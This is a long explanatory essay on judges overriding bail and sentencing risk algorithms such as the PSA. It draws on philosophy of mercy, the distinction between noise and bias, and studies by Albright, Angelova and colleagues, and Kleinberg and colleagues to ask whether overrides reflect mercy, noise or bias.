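# Whether judges' overrides of bail and sentencing algorithms add mercy or bias

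## How bail and sentencing algorithms advise judges

In much of the United States, a judge deciding whether to release someone after an arrest receives a statistical estimate of how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again. Some states provide a similar estimate at sentencing. These estimates come from risk assessment tools, formulas that convert facts about a defendant, mostly age and criminal record, into a risk score. Many courts attach a recommendation to the score, such as release without bail. The judge still makes the decision and can override the recommendation by deciding differently, for any reason. Close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used such a tool at the bail stage in 2019, according to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a research summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an organisation that helps courts adopt them.

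Judges often override the tools, and people disagree about how to interpret the overrides. Suppose a judge releases a woman whom the tool rated high risk, after hearing that she has just found work and looks after her father. Her lawyer would call that compassion. A statistician might point out that the judge in the next courtroom would have detained her. A civil rights lawyer might ask whether a Black woman with the same record and family duties would also have been released. All three descriptions can fit one decision, and the case file rarely shows which is right. Telling them apart requires looking at patterns across many cases. A rule holding judges to the tool would discard something valuable if overrides are mostly thoughtful leniency, but it might spare some defendants an injustice if they are mostly arbitrary or discriminatory.

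### From arrest to the bail hearing

Judges usually make bail decisions quickly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the process in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed each defendant after booking at the jail and calculated a risk score. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that this pace is normal across the United States, where more than 10 million people a year enter jail after an arrest.

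The judge has roughly four choices. The mildest is release on recognizance, where the defendant goes home after promising to return to court. Under supervised release, the defendant has to report to court staff by phone or in person, and may have to wear an electronic monitor or keep a curfew. Money bail makes release depend on a payment, so the same order can free one person and hold another who has less money. The judge can also order detention, in which case no payment will secure release. Courts tend to treat detention as a separate legal question. Under the *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2022), for example, the judge decides whether to detain the defendant before considering conditions of release.

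Defendants at the bail stage have not been convicted, so the law limits what a judge may consider. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a judge may lawfully consider only two outcomes, court appearance and public safety. The law is narrower in New York, where the decision depends mainly on whether the defendant will return to court, according to *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), a report by the two research teams that rebuilt the city's tool, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York. Pity alone is therefore not, strictly, a ground for release. A judge can properly notice something that makes a defendant more likely to return, or see that a lighter condition would be enough, since the law calls for the least restraint that will work.

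When judges sentence someone after conviction, the risk of another offence still counts in many states, but so do the gravity of the crime, how far the offender was to blame (culpability) and the punishment they have earned (desert). Federal law, for example, directs judges towards a sentence that both provides just punishment and protects the public. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judging, also note that judges may weigh retribution and deterrence on top of any prediction. A sentencing judge can therefore accept a risk score as correct and still have a good legal reason to depart from the advice based on it. Youth, for example, tends to raise a risk score, but many people think it makes an offender less to blame. At a bail hearing, only its effect on risk would matter.

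### From a record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) shows how a bail tool turns a criminal record into advice. The philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases. *Implementing the PSA*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as having adopted it statewide. Many counties elsewhere have also adopted it. The PSA uses nine facts that staff can take from administrative records. Its developers estimated how strongly each fact was associated with later misconduct and rounded the results to whole-number points.

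The points are used to calculate three outputs: a score for failure to appear, a score for new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent arrest. A failure to appear is a missed hearing that led the court to issue a warrant or take a similar step. A new arrest counts even if it led only to a citation or summons.

Dana, an invented defendant, is 30 and charged with shoplifting. She has another charge pending and one past misdemeanor conviction, and she missed one court date last year. The point values below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

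| Recorded fact | Points for failure to appear | Points for new arrest | Dana's points (appear / arrest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | none | 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 / 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 for a prior conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | (as above) | 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | none | 1, or 2 for three or more | 0 / 0 |
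| Missed court in past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | 2 / 1 |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | none | 0 / 0 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | none | 2 | 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4 / 5** |

The tool then converts each total to a score on its own scale, from 1 (best) to 6. Dana's four points for failure to appear become a score of 4, and her five points for new arrest also become a 4. A separate count for violence gives her one point for the pending charge and one for the old conviction. She isn't flagged for violence because her total of two is below the threshold of four.

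The scores become advice only through a local policy table, the release conditions matrix, which pairs each combination of scores with a level of release. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* puts Dana's scores of 4 and 4 at the second of three levels. She would go home, receive reminders of her court dates and check in with court staff at least twice a month. In the county's table, her first score corresponds to a 71% likelihood of appearing in court and her second to a 78% likelihood of staying free of arrest. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the same pair of scores at the fourth of five risk levels.

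Age alone can change the result. If Dana were 22, she would get two more points, which would raise her new-arrest score to 5, and Boone County would have her check in every week. The current charge has little effect. A 30-year-old with a clean record who is charged with serious violence gets the best possible score on both scales, plus two of the four points needed for a violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges this problem and notes that many jurisdictions tell judges to consider a higher level for certain violent charges, whatever the score.

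The guide also lists other things a judge should consider, including the views of the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and any victims, and the defendant's job, family and housing. Much of this is private information, meaning that the judge can see it but the algorithm does not use it. This is probably the best reason for letting judges override the algorithm. For the same reason, the guide avoids the word "recommendation", though most researchers use it, and speaks of "presumptive" conditions, meaning a starting point for a judge who knows nothing further. The guide leaves detention out of the matrix because it requires a separate hearing. It also leaves out money bail, though Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* acknowledges that many courts put it back in.

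### How well the scores predict

In most courts, the algorithm that advises judges is a checklist with points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most tools now in use rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one working system, used by Pennsylvania's parole board, that was built on advanced machine learning, in which a computer searches data for complicated patterns.

Researchers disagree about how COMPAS, a commercial tool that dominates public debate on the subject, works. Albright describes it as a black-box machine-learning model, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that point to something close to a plain weighted sum. The company publishes little about how the tool works, but the reconstructions are some evidence that it uses the simpler model.

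In New York City, the research teams deliberately kept the algorithm simple. They tested about 2,000 candidate facts, kept eight, and chose a standard statistical formula over machine learning so that defendants could inspect a score, challenge it and have it corrected at the hearing. Machine learning is used mainly in research, as a benchmark for judges' decisions.

The usual measure of a tool's accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. If two released defendants are picked at random, one who went on to miss court and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the one who missed court the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Sentencing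 tools vary more, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.57 to 0.75 among the larger studies.

Whether 0.64 is good depends on what it is compared with. The 2021 review described the pretrial tools' performance as typically good to excellent. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that once promoted the tools and then turned against them, considered a figure of 0.644 for the PSA's failure-to-appear score. It concluded in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) that this level of accuracy could not justify restricting anyone's liberty. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that the tools should be compared with a judge guessing unaided in a few minutes, and that statistical predictions are generally more accurate than human ones. Both positions can be right, because a tool may outperform the judge and still be too inaccurate to justify jailing someone.

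Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, followed 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico court districts that use the PSA. Among released defendants, 90% of those with the best failure-to-appear score came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the worst. The share with no new crime fell from 92% in the best category to about 60% in the worst. The scores do separate lower-risk from higher-risk defendants, but a judge who releases someone with the worst score still has a roughly even chance of seeing them appear. Violence is harder to predict. An earlier study of New Mexico's largest county, which Severson and colleagues cite, found an AUC of only 0.57. All these figures describe people whom judges chose to release, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

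### Prediction and recommendation

An AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, but it doesn't show where in the ranking release should stop. Somebody has to decide that on other grounds. Albright stresses the difference between a prediction, which estimates what a defendant will do, and a recommendation, which is a policy based on that prediction. The same scores can be used for very different policies.

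Albright's evidence comes from Kentucky. The state's tool at the time scored defendants from 0 to 24 points and classed them as low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and over). Until June 2011, judges could be told a defendant's risk level but got no recommendation with it. A new law then made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright calculates that if legislators had wanted only to match judges' existing habits, they would have set the cutoff below 4 points instead of below 14.

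The scoring method stayed the same throughout, so Albright could estimate the effect of the advice alone. She compared cases just below and just above the high-risk line, before and after the law, and adjusted for some judges having previously ignored the risk level. Release without money bail rose by 30 to 40% among cases near the line. If judges had cared only about the information in the score, a recommendation based on that same score should not have changed their decisions. Albright argues that official advice protects judges from blame when a release goes wrong. Her results fit that explanation, though she did not directly measure what judges feared.

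The research teams that rebuilt New York City's tool ran the old and new versions on the same sample of cases from 2014. The AUC barely changed, from 0.670 to 0.677, but the share of defendants recommended for release on recognizance rose from 34.8% to 88.4%. Nearly all of that increase came from where the teams set the cut-offs. They chose to recommend release for as many people as possible without projecting more missed court dates than the city already had. They also varied the cut-offs by charge. On a scale where 25 is the best score, a release recommendation requires 12 for a misdemeanor, 16 for a non-violent felony and 19 for a violent felony.

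### Lenient and harsh overrides

An override is lenient if it treats the defendant less severely than the tool recommended, and harsh if it treats the defendant more severely. For example, a Boone County judge would make a lenient override by releasing Dana on her promise to return, with no check-ins, and a harsh one by keeping her in jail.

Lenient overrides alone cannot show that judicial discretion is merciful, though its defenders naturally point to them. A judge who overrides the tool in 35 of 100 cases, 10 times to be more lenient and 25 times to be harsher, is on balance more severe than the tool. Even if the numbers were equal, the overrides could still be biased if the lenient ones went mostly to one group of defendants and the harsh ones to another.

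The count of harsh and lenient overrides also depends on who wrote the policy table. Kentucky's 2011 law recommended leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so judges could override it only by being harsher. In New York City's 2014 sample, judges released 65.4% of defendants on recognizance at the first hearing. The old tool recommended this for 34.8% of defendants, so judges were more lenient than recommended in at least roughly three in ten cases. The new tool recommended it for 88.4%, which makes the same rulings harsher than recommended in more than a fifth of cases.

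## How mercy, noise and bias can be told apart

Counting lenient and harsh overrides doesn't show why judges made them. To sort them into mercy, noise and bias, a researcher needs a definition of each and evidence that would differ depending on which one caused the override. Definitions of mercy come from philosophers and legal theorists, who have argued about it for centuries, mostly with sentencing in mind, while definitions of noise come from psychology and economics.

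### What philosophers mean by mercy

Seneca, the Roman Stoic, described mercy as stopping short of a punishment that one could deservedly impose. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, builds on this by defining mercy as charity towards a wrongdoer that justifies punishing less than justice requires. Rulers have let offenders off for bribes, to save the cost of a trial or to relieve crowded prisons. Tasioulas doesn't count this as mercy, even where it was sensible, because the rulers weren't responding to the offender's own predicament. By the same test, a judge who releases people because the jail is full is being lenient, perhaps rightly, but not merciful.

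Tasioulas draws four grounds for mercy from legal practice. The offender may have had a brutal or deprived upbringing. The crime may have come out of circumstances that would test anyone, such as years of violence from a partner. Some other misfortune may make the full sentence cruel, as with a father who breaks the law by not fitting smoke detectors and then loses his whole family in a fire. Or the offender may have repented and changed. These are all reasons to think that the punishment would be too hard on this particular person, even though the offender still deserves it in full.

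In *Mercy and legal justice*, a chapter of *Forgiveness and Mercy*, his book with Jean Hampton, Murphy (1988) asks how mercy can be a virtue. A judge who tempers justice departs from it, and departing from justice is a vice, so mercy would be "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality". *Mercy in Context*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, lists several other theorists who share this worry and think that criminal courts cannot show mercy without contradicting their own purpose.

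Murphy's solution was to look for mercy outside the criminal court. A judge must do justice, but a creditor only has a right to be paid and can give it up without wronging anyone. His example is Shylock in *The Merchant of Venice*, who could have waived his claim to a pound of Antonio's flesh. Ransome (2008), in *Above the Sceptred Sway*, replies that Shylock had no moral right to the flesh, so letting Antonio off would have been justice rather than mercy.

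Tasioulas defends mercy in the criminal court by treating justice as one value among several. He thinks a sentence is meant to communicate condemnation. The father who lost his family is already consumed by remorse, so imposing the full sentence to make him face what he did would be partly gratuitous. This seems a reasonable answer to Murphy, though it depends on accepting Tasioulas's view of what punishment is for.

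Philosophers also disagree about whether a judge can ever owe anyone mercy, and this matters for reading court data. Ransome holds, as many do, that a merciful judge has no obligation to be lenient and that the offender has no claim to leniency. A judge could then properly spare one of two identical offenders and not the other, and her record would look random. Tasioulas thinks that only a duty of mercy could justify a judge's setting aside her duty to do justice, and that the grounds for mercy recur from case to case. A judge who agrees will treat the next repentant offender like the last one, which leaves a pattern that a researcher can find.

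Research on overrides therefore has to define mercy roughly as Tasioulas does, as leniency given for a reason that concerns the person or the case and that the judge would apply to others in the same position. This definition partly answers Ross Harrison's objection that mercy treats like cases differently.

### Mercy, equity and accurate judgement

Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, connects mercy with the Greek idea of *epieikeia*, or equity. Aristotle argued that lawmakers have to write in general terms, so any law will fit some cases badly, and a good judge corrects for this. Nussbaum argues that a judge who studies a case closely, much as a reader follows a character in a novel, will mostly find circumstances that count in the offender's favour. According to Ransome, she concedes that this is still only a more exact kind of justice, and that mercy has to mean "a gentleness going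 beyond due proportion". Ransome rejects that last step because he thinks that once equity has identified the right punishment, going below it is as unjust as going above it.

Much of what people call mercy is equity. Tasioulas notes that for centuries the English legal system relied on the prerogative of mercy to separate accidental killers from deliberate ones, because the law of murder did not distinguish between them. The accidental killers did not deserve the penalty for murder, so sparing them was a matter of justice.

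A risk tool's policy table is a general rule too. Dana, the invented shoplifter with scores of 4 and 4, would go home under Boone County's table with check-ins at least twice a month. Suppose her judge drops the check-ins. The judge may have learned that Dana missed last year's hearing because she was in hospital, and concluded that she is more likely to appear than her score indicates. That is an accurate judgement of low risk. Or the check-ins may clash with Dana's night shifts, and the judge may think a text message would do the same job. That is equity, because the judge keeps the rule's purpose but changes how it applies. It is closer to mercy if Dana is exactly as risky as her score indicates and the check-ins would help, but the judge drops them because her mother is dying two hundred miles away. The court's records would show the same lenient override in all three cases.

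Even a recorded reason may not show whether an override was merciful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as private information and treat it as a clue to future behaviour. Tasioulas argues that remorse can be a ground for mercy, and that repentance straight after the act can also make the offence itself less grave, in which case it falls under equity. A judge who writes "remorseful" in the file might mean any of these.

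### Whether bail leaves room for mercy

On a strict reading, bail leaves no room for mercy. Tasioulas limits mercy to the punishment of wrongdoers, and a defendant awaiting trial has not been convicted. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, another *Texas Law Review* article, similarly argues that if a defendant owes society no debt, there is nothing to forgive. A judge who releases someone the state had no good reason to hold has done her duty, and calling the release mercy implies that the defendant deserved jail.

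Murphy's example of a creditor who waives a debt suggests that mercy can apply outside punishment. Perhaps a bail judge is likewise sometimes entitled, but not obliged, to detain a risky defendant, and can show mercy by releasing them. The comparison is weak in that the creditor gives up her own money, whereas the judge puts other people's safety at risk. According to Tasioulas, Harrison uses this difference to argue against mercy by the state in general.

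Legal limits on bail decisions may also rule the option out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who are allowed to consider only facts that bear on pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

Ransome separates the strict sense of mercy from a looser one, which is forbearance by anyone who has another person in their power. A captor who decides not to hurt a captive shows mercy in this looser sense, even if the captivity is wrong and the captor was obliged to relent. Bail leaves plenty of room for this kind of mercy, because a judge has to decide how much risk would justify jailing someone, and jail does more damage to a person who would lose a job or leave children without a carer. A judge in the city Angelova and colleagues studied probably could not lawfully count that damage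 for its own sake. Some judges may count it anyway, and researchers can look for signs that they do.

Philosophers disagree about whether leniency for the sake of an offender's family, such as their children, is mercy. Tasioulas says it is not, because the reason lies outside the offender. He is answering Alwynne Smart, who thought sparing innocent people was one justification for mercy. A researcher probably does not need to settle this dispute, since on either view the judge has a reason she can state and apply to other parents.

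### Noise and bias

Noise means that similar cases are decided differently for no relevant reason. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish several forms in their 2021 book *Noise*. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one judge detains 20% of defendants and a colleague with the same mix of cases detains 40%. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges rank cases. Two judges might each detain 30% of defendants, but one is harsher about missed court dates and the other about old convictions. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's decisions, such as ruling differently on the same file in the morning and the afternoon. The economist Mullainathan draws on the book to describe a justice system in which similar defendants fare very differently before different judges, and before the same judge on different days.

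Pattern noise overlaps with mercy. Suppose that one judge always goes easier on young parents and her colleagues do not. Kahneman and his co-authors would call the difference between courtrooms noise, because a parent's treatment depends on which judge hears the case, but the judge would say she is acting on principle. More data would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether being a young parent is a relevant reason for leniency.

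In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, an algorithm's prediction depends only on recorded facts, *X*, while a judge's prediction depends on *X*, on informative private information, *U*, and on noise, *ε*, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner. A researcher who has only *X* cannot separate the effects of *U* from those of *ε*, so an override that the researcher cannot explain may still have had a good reason. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* similarly notes that a judge may respond to many factors that a statistician never observes.

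Bias means systematically treating one group worse than another when their members are alike in the ways that matter to the decision. Random errors tend to cancel out between groups over many cases, but bias does not. Bias can also affect how a judge applies a sound principle. A judge may sincerely believe in releasing people who care for small children, but be more likely to believe a white mother than a Black mother who says she does.

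### Thresholds and rankings

Angelova and colleagues give a simple model of how a judge comes to override. She uses the risk score, the recommendation, the recorded facts and her private information to estimate the chance of misconduct, *h*. Her personal threshold, *τ*, is the highest risk she will accept, and she releases the defendant when *h* ≤ *τ*. The algorithm's recommendation follows the same rule, using the risk score instead of *h* and the policymakers' cut-off instead of *τ*.

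In this model, a judge may override the algorithm because her threshold differs from the policymakers' cut-off, or because she ranks defendants differently. Her ranking may differ because she weighs the recorded facts differently or because she uses private information, and either could make her more or less accurate. Many bail tools are deliberately simple, so a judge might weigh the same facts better than the tool does. Her private information might be an aggravating fact in the pretrial report, but it might also be something irrelevant. Angelova and colleagues cite research on judges whose decisions shifted with the local football team's results.

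To separate threshold from ranking, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 90% with the lowest scores. The measure is

Δ = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate),

where each rate is a share of the people released. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in her threshold has a Δ of zero. If Δ is positive, she ranks people less accurately than the algorithm does, and if it is negative, she ranks them more accurately.

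In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 80 have a 10% risk of misconduct and 20 have a 40% risk. The algorithm recommends releasing the 80, and on average eight of them will commit misconduct. Three judges override it in different ways.

| | Low-risk people released | High-risk people released | Expected misconduct | Misconduct rate | Algorithm's rate at the same number of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
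| Algorithm | 80 | 0 | 8 | 10% | 10% |
| Judge A | 80 | 10 | 12 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Judge B | 70 | 10 | 11 | 13.75% | 10% |
| Judge C | 70 | 10 (true risk 5%) | 7.5 | 9.4% | 10% |

Judge A is more lenient than the algorithm but no worse at ranking people by risk. She releases the 80 people the algorithm would release, plus ten high-risk people, and her misconduct rate is 13.3%, compared with the algorithm's 10%. An algorithm set to release 90 people would release the same 80 and any ten of the rest, and its rate would also be 13.3%.

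Judge B releases 80 people, as many as the algorithm would, but she jails ten from the low-risk group and frees ten from the high-risk group. The swap adds three expected cases of misconduct without reducing the number of people jailed. She may have picked both groups of ten on a whim, or she may have freed ten young parents because she thought jail would harm them more. The expected misconduct rate among the people she releases is 13.75% either way, and it would be the same if the ten she freed were white and the ten she jailed were Black. A test of accuracy therefore cannot tell noise, mercy and bias apart.

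Mercy would explain why Judge B freed ten young parents, but not why the judge jailed ten other people who were safer. A judge moved only by mercy would decide more like Judge A, though A's result does not rule out bias. The high-risk defendants all carry the same risk, so Judge A's Δ would still be zero if all ten she freed were white.

Judge C makes the same swap as B but uses private information. The ten high-scoring people she frees have a true risk of only 5%, perhaps because each has a relative who will drive them to court. The ten she leaves in jail must then average 75%, since the whole group averages 40%. Her misconduct rate is about 9.4%, below the algorithm's 10%, and accurate judgement is enough to explain the difference. The difference is half a case of misconduct in 80 releases, so a researcher would need far more releases to tell C's skill from luck.

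### Missing outcomes and missing aims

The example is artificial because it gives everyone's true risk. In a real court, nobody learns whether the ten people whom Judge B jailed would have come back. Outcomes exist only for released defendants, who are not a random sample of all defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A researcher can count the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge released. The rate for the algorithm is harder to find, because it would have released some people whom the judge held.

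Estimating the risk of jailed defendants from the outcomes of released ones can make the algorithm look better than it is. Suppose that 20 of the 80 low-scoring defendants have a 25% risk of misconduct, and that judges can see this and jail them. The other 60 have a 5% risk. A researcher who looked only at those 60 would conclude that the algorithm could release all 80 with 5% misconduct, when the real figure is 10%. A judge who released 80 people with 7% misconduct would appear to do worse than the algorithm, although she did better.

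Guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released does not help much. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none would have committed misconduct, and then that all would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. Their preferred method relies on courts assigning cases quasi-randomly, by rota or shift, so that judges see comparable defendants. Some of the defendants a lenient judge releases then resemble those a strict judge jails, and their conduct suggests what the jailed defendants would have done.

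Even with complete data on outcomes, judges may be pursuing aims that the algorithm does not measure, which economists call the omitted payoff problem. Suppose the ten high-risk people Judge B freed were at risk only of missing court, while the ten she jailed posed a risk of violence. She accepted four expected missed hearings to avoid one expected arrest for violence, which many people would think a good trade. She would still score worse for it on a test that counts all misconduct equally.

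Researchers can check for this by counting each kind of misconduct separately. Aims that no record contains, such as keeping parents with their children, are harder to allow for. In the model, a judge with that aim has a higher threshold for parents than for other people. Angelova and colleagues accept that such a judge might do worse than the algorithm without misjudging anyone's risk, but they add that she would still be falling short of her legal mandate.

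That reply does not apply at sentencing, where judges may lawfully weigh factors besides risk. Angelova and colleagues say this makes it hard to measure the accuracy of sentencing judges' discretion in the same way.

### What further evidence would distinguish them

An override is evidence of mercy if the judge's reason for it is both stable and relevant. A judge who frees parents with high risk scores on principle should do so on any day of the week, whether or not she likes the defendant. Whether a reason is relevant is a moral and legal question. A judge might reliably favour people who went to her old school, but that would not be mercy because the school is irrelevant. Asking judges for their reasons helps, though people are sometimes wrong about their own motives.

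Noise is hard to establish, because unpredictable decisions may only mean that the researcher lacks some of the facts. Stronger evidence comes from giving many judges the same case, giving one judge the same case twice, or finding that something plainly irrelevant changes decisions. Predictable decisions can also be a bad sign. *Judicial analytics* proposes testing how well a researcher can forecast a decision before the judge has heard the case, and uses half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges as an illustration. If such forecasts are accurate, the facts that came out at the hearing may have mattered little.

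To show bias, a researcher has to compare groups that are alike in relevant ways, including risk and family duties. A gap in raw release rates is not enough, and statistical tests for racial bias that go beyond raw rates also have to account for selective labels.

One judge's overrides can contain mercy, bias and noise. Suppose that 400 equally high-risk defendants come before her over several years, and that half of them look after small children. She releases 120 of the 200 carers and only 20 of the others, so caring for a child evidently influences her decisions. But although half the carers are white and half are Black, she releases 80 of the white carers and only 40 of the Black ones. She jails the other 20 white carers, and neither she nor anyone else can say how they differed from the 80 she released.

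## Machine-learning simulations of New York bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) compared New York City bail judges' decisions with those a machine-learning algorithm would have made in the same cases. Later researchers have borrowed many of its methods.

The algorithm did not exist when the judges ruled, so they were not overriding it. They did see advice from the city's old tool, a checklist of six items such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and a full-time occupation. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the judges' decisions (made with whatever help the checklist gave) to the algorithm's, but did not study when judges departed from the checklist. Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, studied judges who overrode a tool in use. The New York results still matter for overrides because they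 suggest how often a judge knows better when she disagrees with a statistical forecast.

### The data and the algorithm

The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 required a judge to decide on release. Most of the others began with a police ticket instead of a bail hearing, or ended at the first court appearance. Judges released 73.6% of these 758,027 defendants, counting those who paid bail, and 15.2% of those released later missed court.

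The algorithm uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns each group a risk estimate. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds a second tree trained to correct the first one's errors, a third to correct the errors that remain, and so on. The combined trees can capture interactions that a points checklist would miss, for instance if an old conviction mattered more for a 20-year-old than for a 50-year-old. The researchers supplied the current charge, criminal record, past missed court dates and age, but not race. They trained the algorithm on one set of cases and tested it on another.

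The model predicts failure to appear, since New York law required judges to consider only that. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "crime" for short, which can mislead a reader who sees only the headline results. The term "flight risk" can mislead too. *Defining Flight Risk*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, points out that older statutes and newer risk tools define it as the risk of missing any future court date. That includes both fleeing the city and forgetting a hearing.

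The algorithm's AUC was 0.707, slightly above the 0.677 of the tool the city later adopted, though the two figures come from different samples. It was best at identifying the highest-risk defendants. Among the 1% it rated riskiest, the predicted chance of missing court was 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them.

### Error or tolerance

Of the high-scoring defendants whom judges released, 56.3% did not come back to court, and police arrested 62.7% again before their cases ended. The share who missed court was a little below the forecast, so judges may have spotted a few safer people, but most of the group were about as risky as the algorithm predicted.

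Judges might instead have known these people were risky but thought jail too harsh a way to prevent a missed hearing, as a merciful judge might. One judge's record doesn't show whether she accepted the risk or misjudged it, because nobody can observe her estimate of it. Comparing strict and lenient judges helps, because cases are assigned quasi-randomly among judges who sit in the same courthouse on the same weekday in the same month.

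Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges differed only in how much risk they would accept, they would have jailed the same people as their lenient colleagues, plus the riskiest of the rest. All the additional defendants they jailed could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did, and the others had lower risk scores.

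This comparison also avoids much of the selective labels problem. The researchers started with everyone the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. They then removed people in order of predicted risk until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Because the simulation only adds people to jail, they never had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

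The second most lenient group of judges had 9.9% fewer missed appearances than the most lenient group. If they had chosen their extra detainees by predicted risk, the reduction would have been 20.1%. On average across the four stricter groups, the algorithm could have matched the judges' reductions in missed appearances while jailing 48.2% as many extra defendants.

The exercise would overstate the algorithm's advantage if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky defendants, since the algorithm starts from their choices. To check, the researchers trained another version only on people whom lenient judges had released and used it to forecast outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If lenient judges had been weeding out defendants with hidden problems, these forecasts would have been too optimistic. The forecasts were about right, which suggests that the stricter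 judges were misranking defendants.

### The simulated gains

The best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by predicted risk and a court releases the lowest-risk defendants first. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed 264, and 113 of those they released missed court. By jailing the same number of people according to the algorithm's ranking, the court could have reduced the number missing court by up to 24.7%, to about 85. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9%, to about 153, with no increase in missed appearances.

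Here the researchers had to guess, because the algorithm would free some people whom judges had held. They assumed these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That would make the algorithm look better than it is if judges jail people for danger signs missing from the data, such as gang tattoos.

So the researchers tried increasingly pessimistic assumptions. In the worst case, which is surely too generous to the judges, everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, missed appearances fell by roughly 14%, which is 58% of the reduction in the main simulation, and jailing fell by roughly 19%, which is 44% of the reduction there.

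The first headline figure is well supported because most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the data include what those people did. A court that aimed for that gain would therefore reverse many lenient decisions. Some of the defendants it newly jailed would have come to court, since even in the riskiest 1% a little under half of those released did so. The simulation cannot measure how jail would harm them.

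Kleinberg and colleagues calculated both figures by assuming that judges would always follow the algorithm. They treat the figures as a guide to the possible gains and accept that overrides could make the results worse or better.

New York might also be unusual, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties from 1990 to 2009, counting rearrests as well as missed court dates. The simulated gains were smaller but still large. The algorithm could have reduced misconduct by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same rate of misconduct.

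### Violence, race and family

The omitted payoff problem could also affect these results, most obviously if judges were trying to prevent violence, regardless of what New York law told them to consider. But defendants who are likely to miss court are also more likely to be arrested for violence. An algorithm trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced arrests for new violent crimes by 15% at the judges' release rate, so judges do not seem to have been accepting more missed hearings to protect public safety.

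About 82% of the defendants were Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9% of those whom judges jailed. Ranking defendants by algorithm, without data on their race, would have raised the second figure slightly, to 90.1%, so it is too simple to say that the algorithm reduces racial disparity. Black defendants would have made up a somewhat larger share of those jailed, and Hispanic defendants a smaller share.

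The researchers then ranked defendants within each racial group and had the algorithm stop jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many as the judges had. This constraint barely increased missed appearances. Even when they capped each minority group's share of the jail population at its share of all defendants, the algorithm led to fewer missed appearances than the judges' decisions. These simulations don't test whether the judges were biased, but they show that a city could have reduced both disparity and missed appearances. It could have done so only by using different cut-offs for different races, which would probably invite a legal challenge.

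Family and employment are harder to account for because the data do not include them. Kleinberg and colleagues turn to a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those eight moved towards the guidelines. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing risk against family and work as they wished would have ignored the guidelines.

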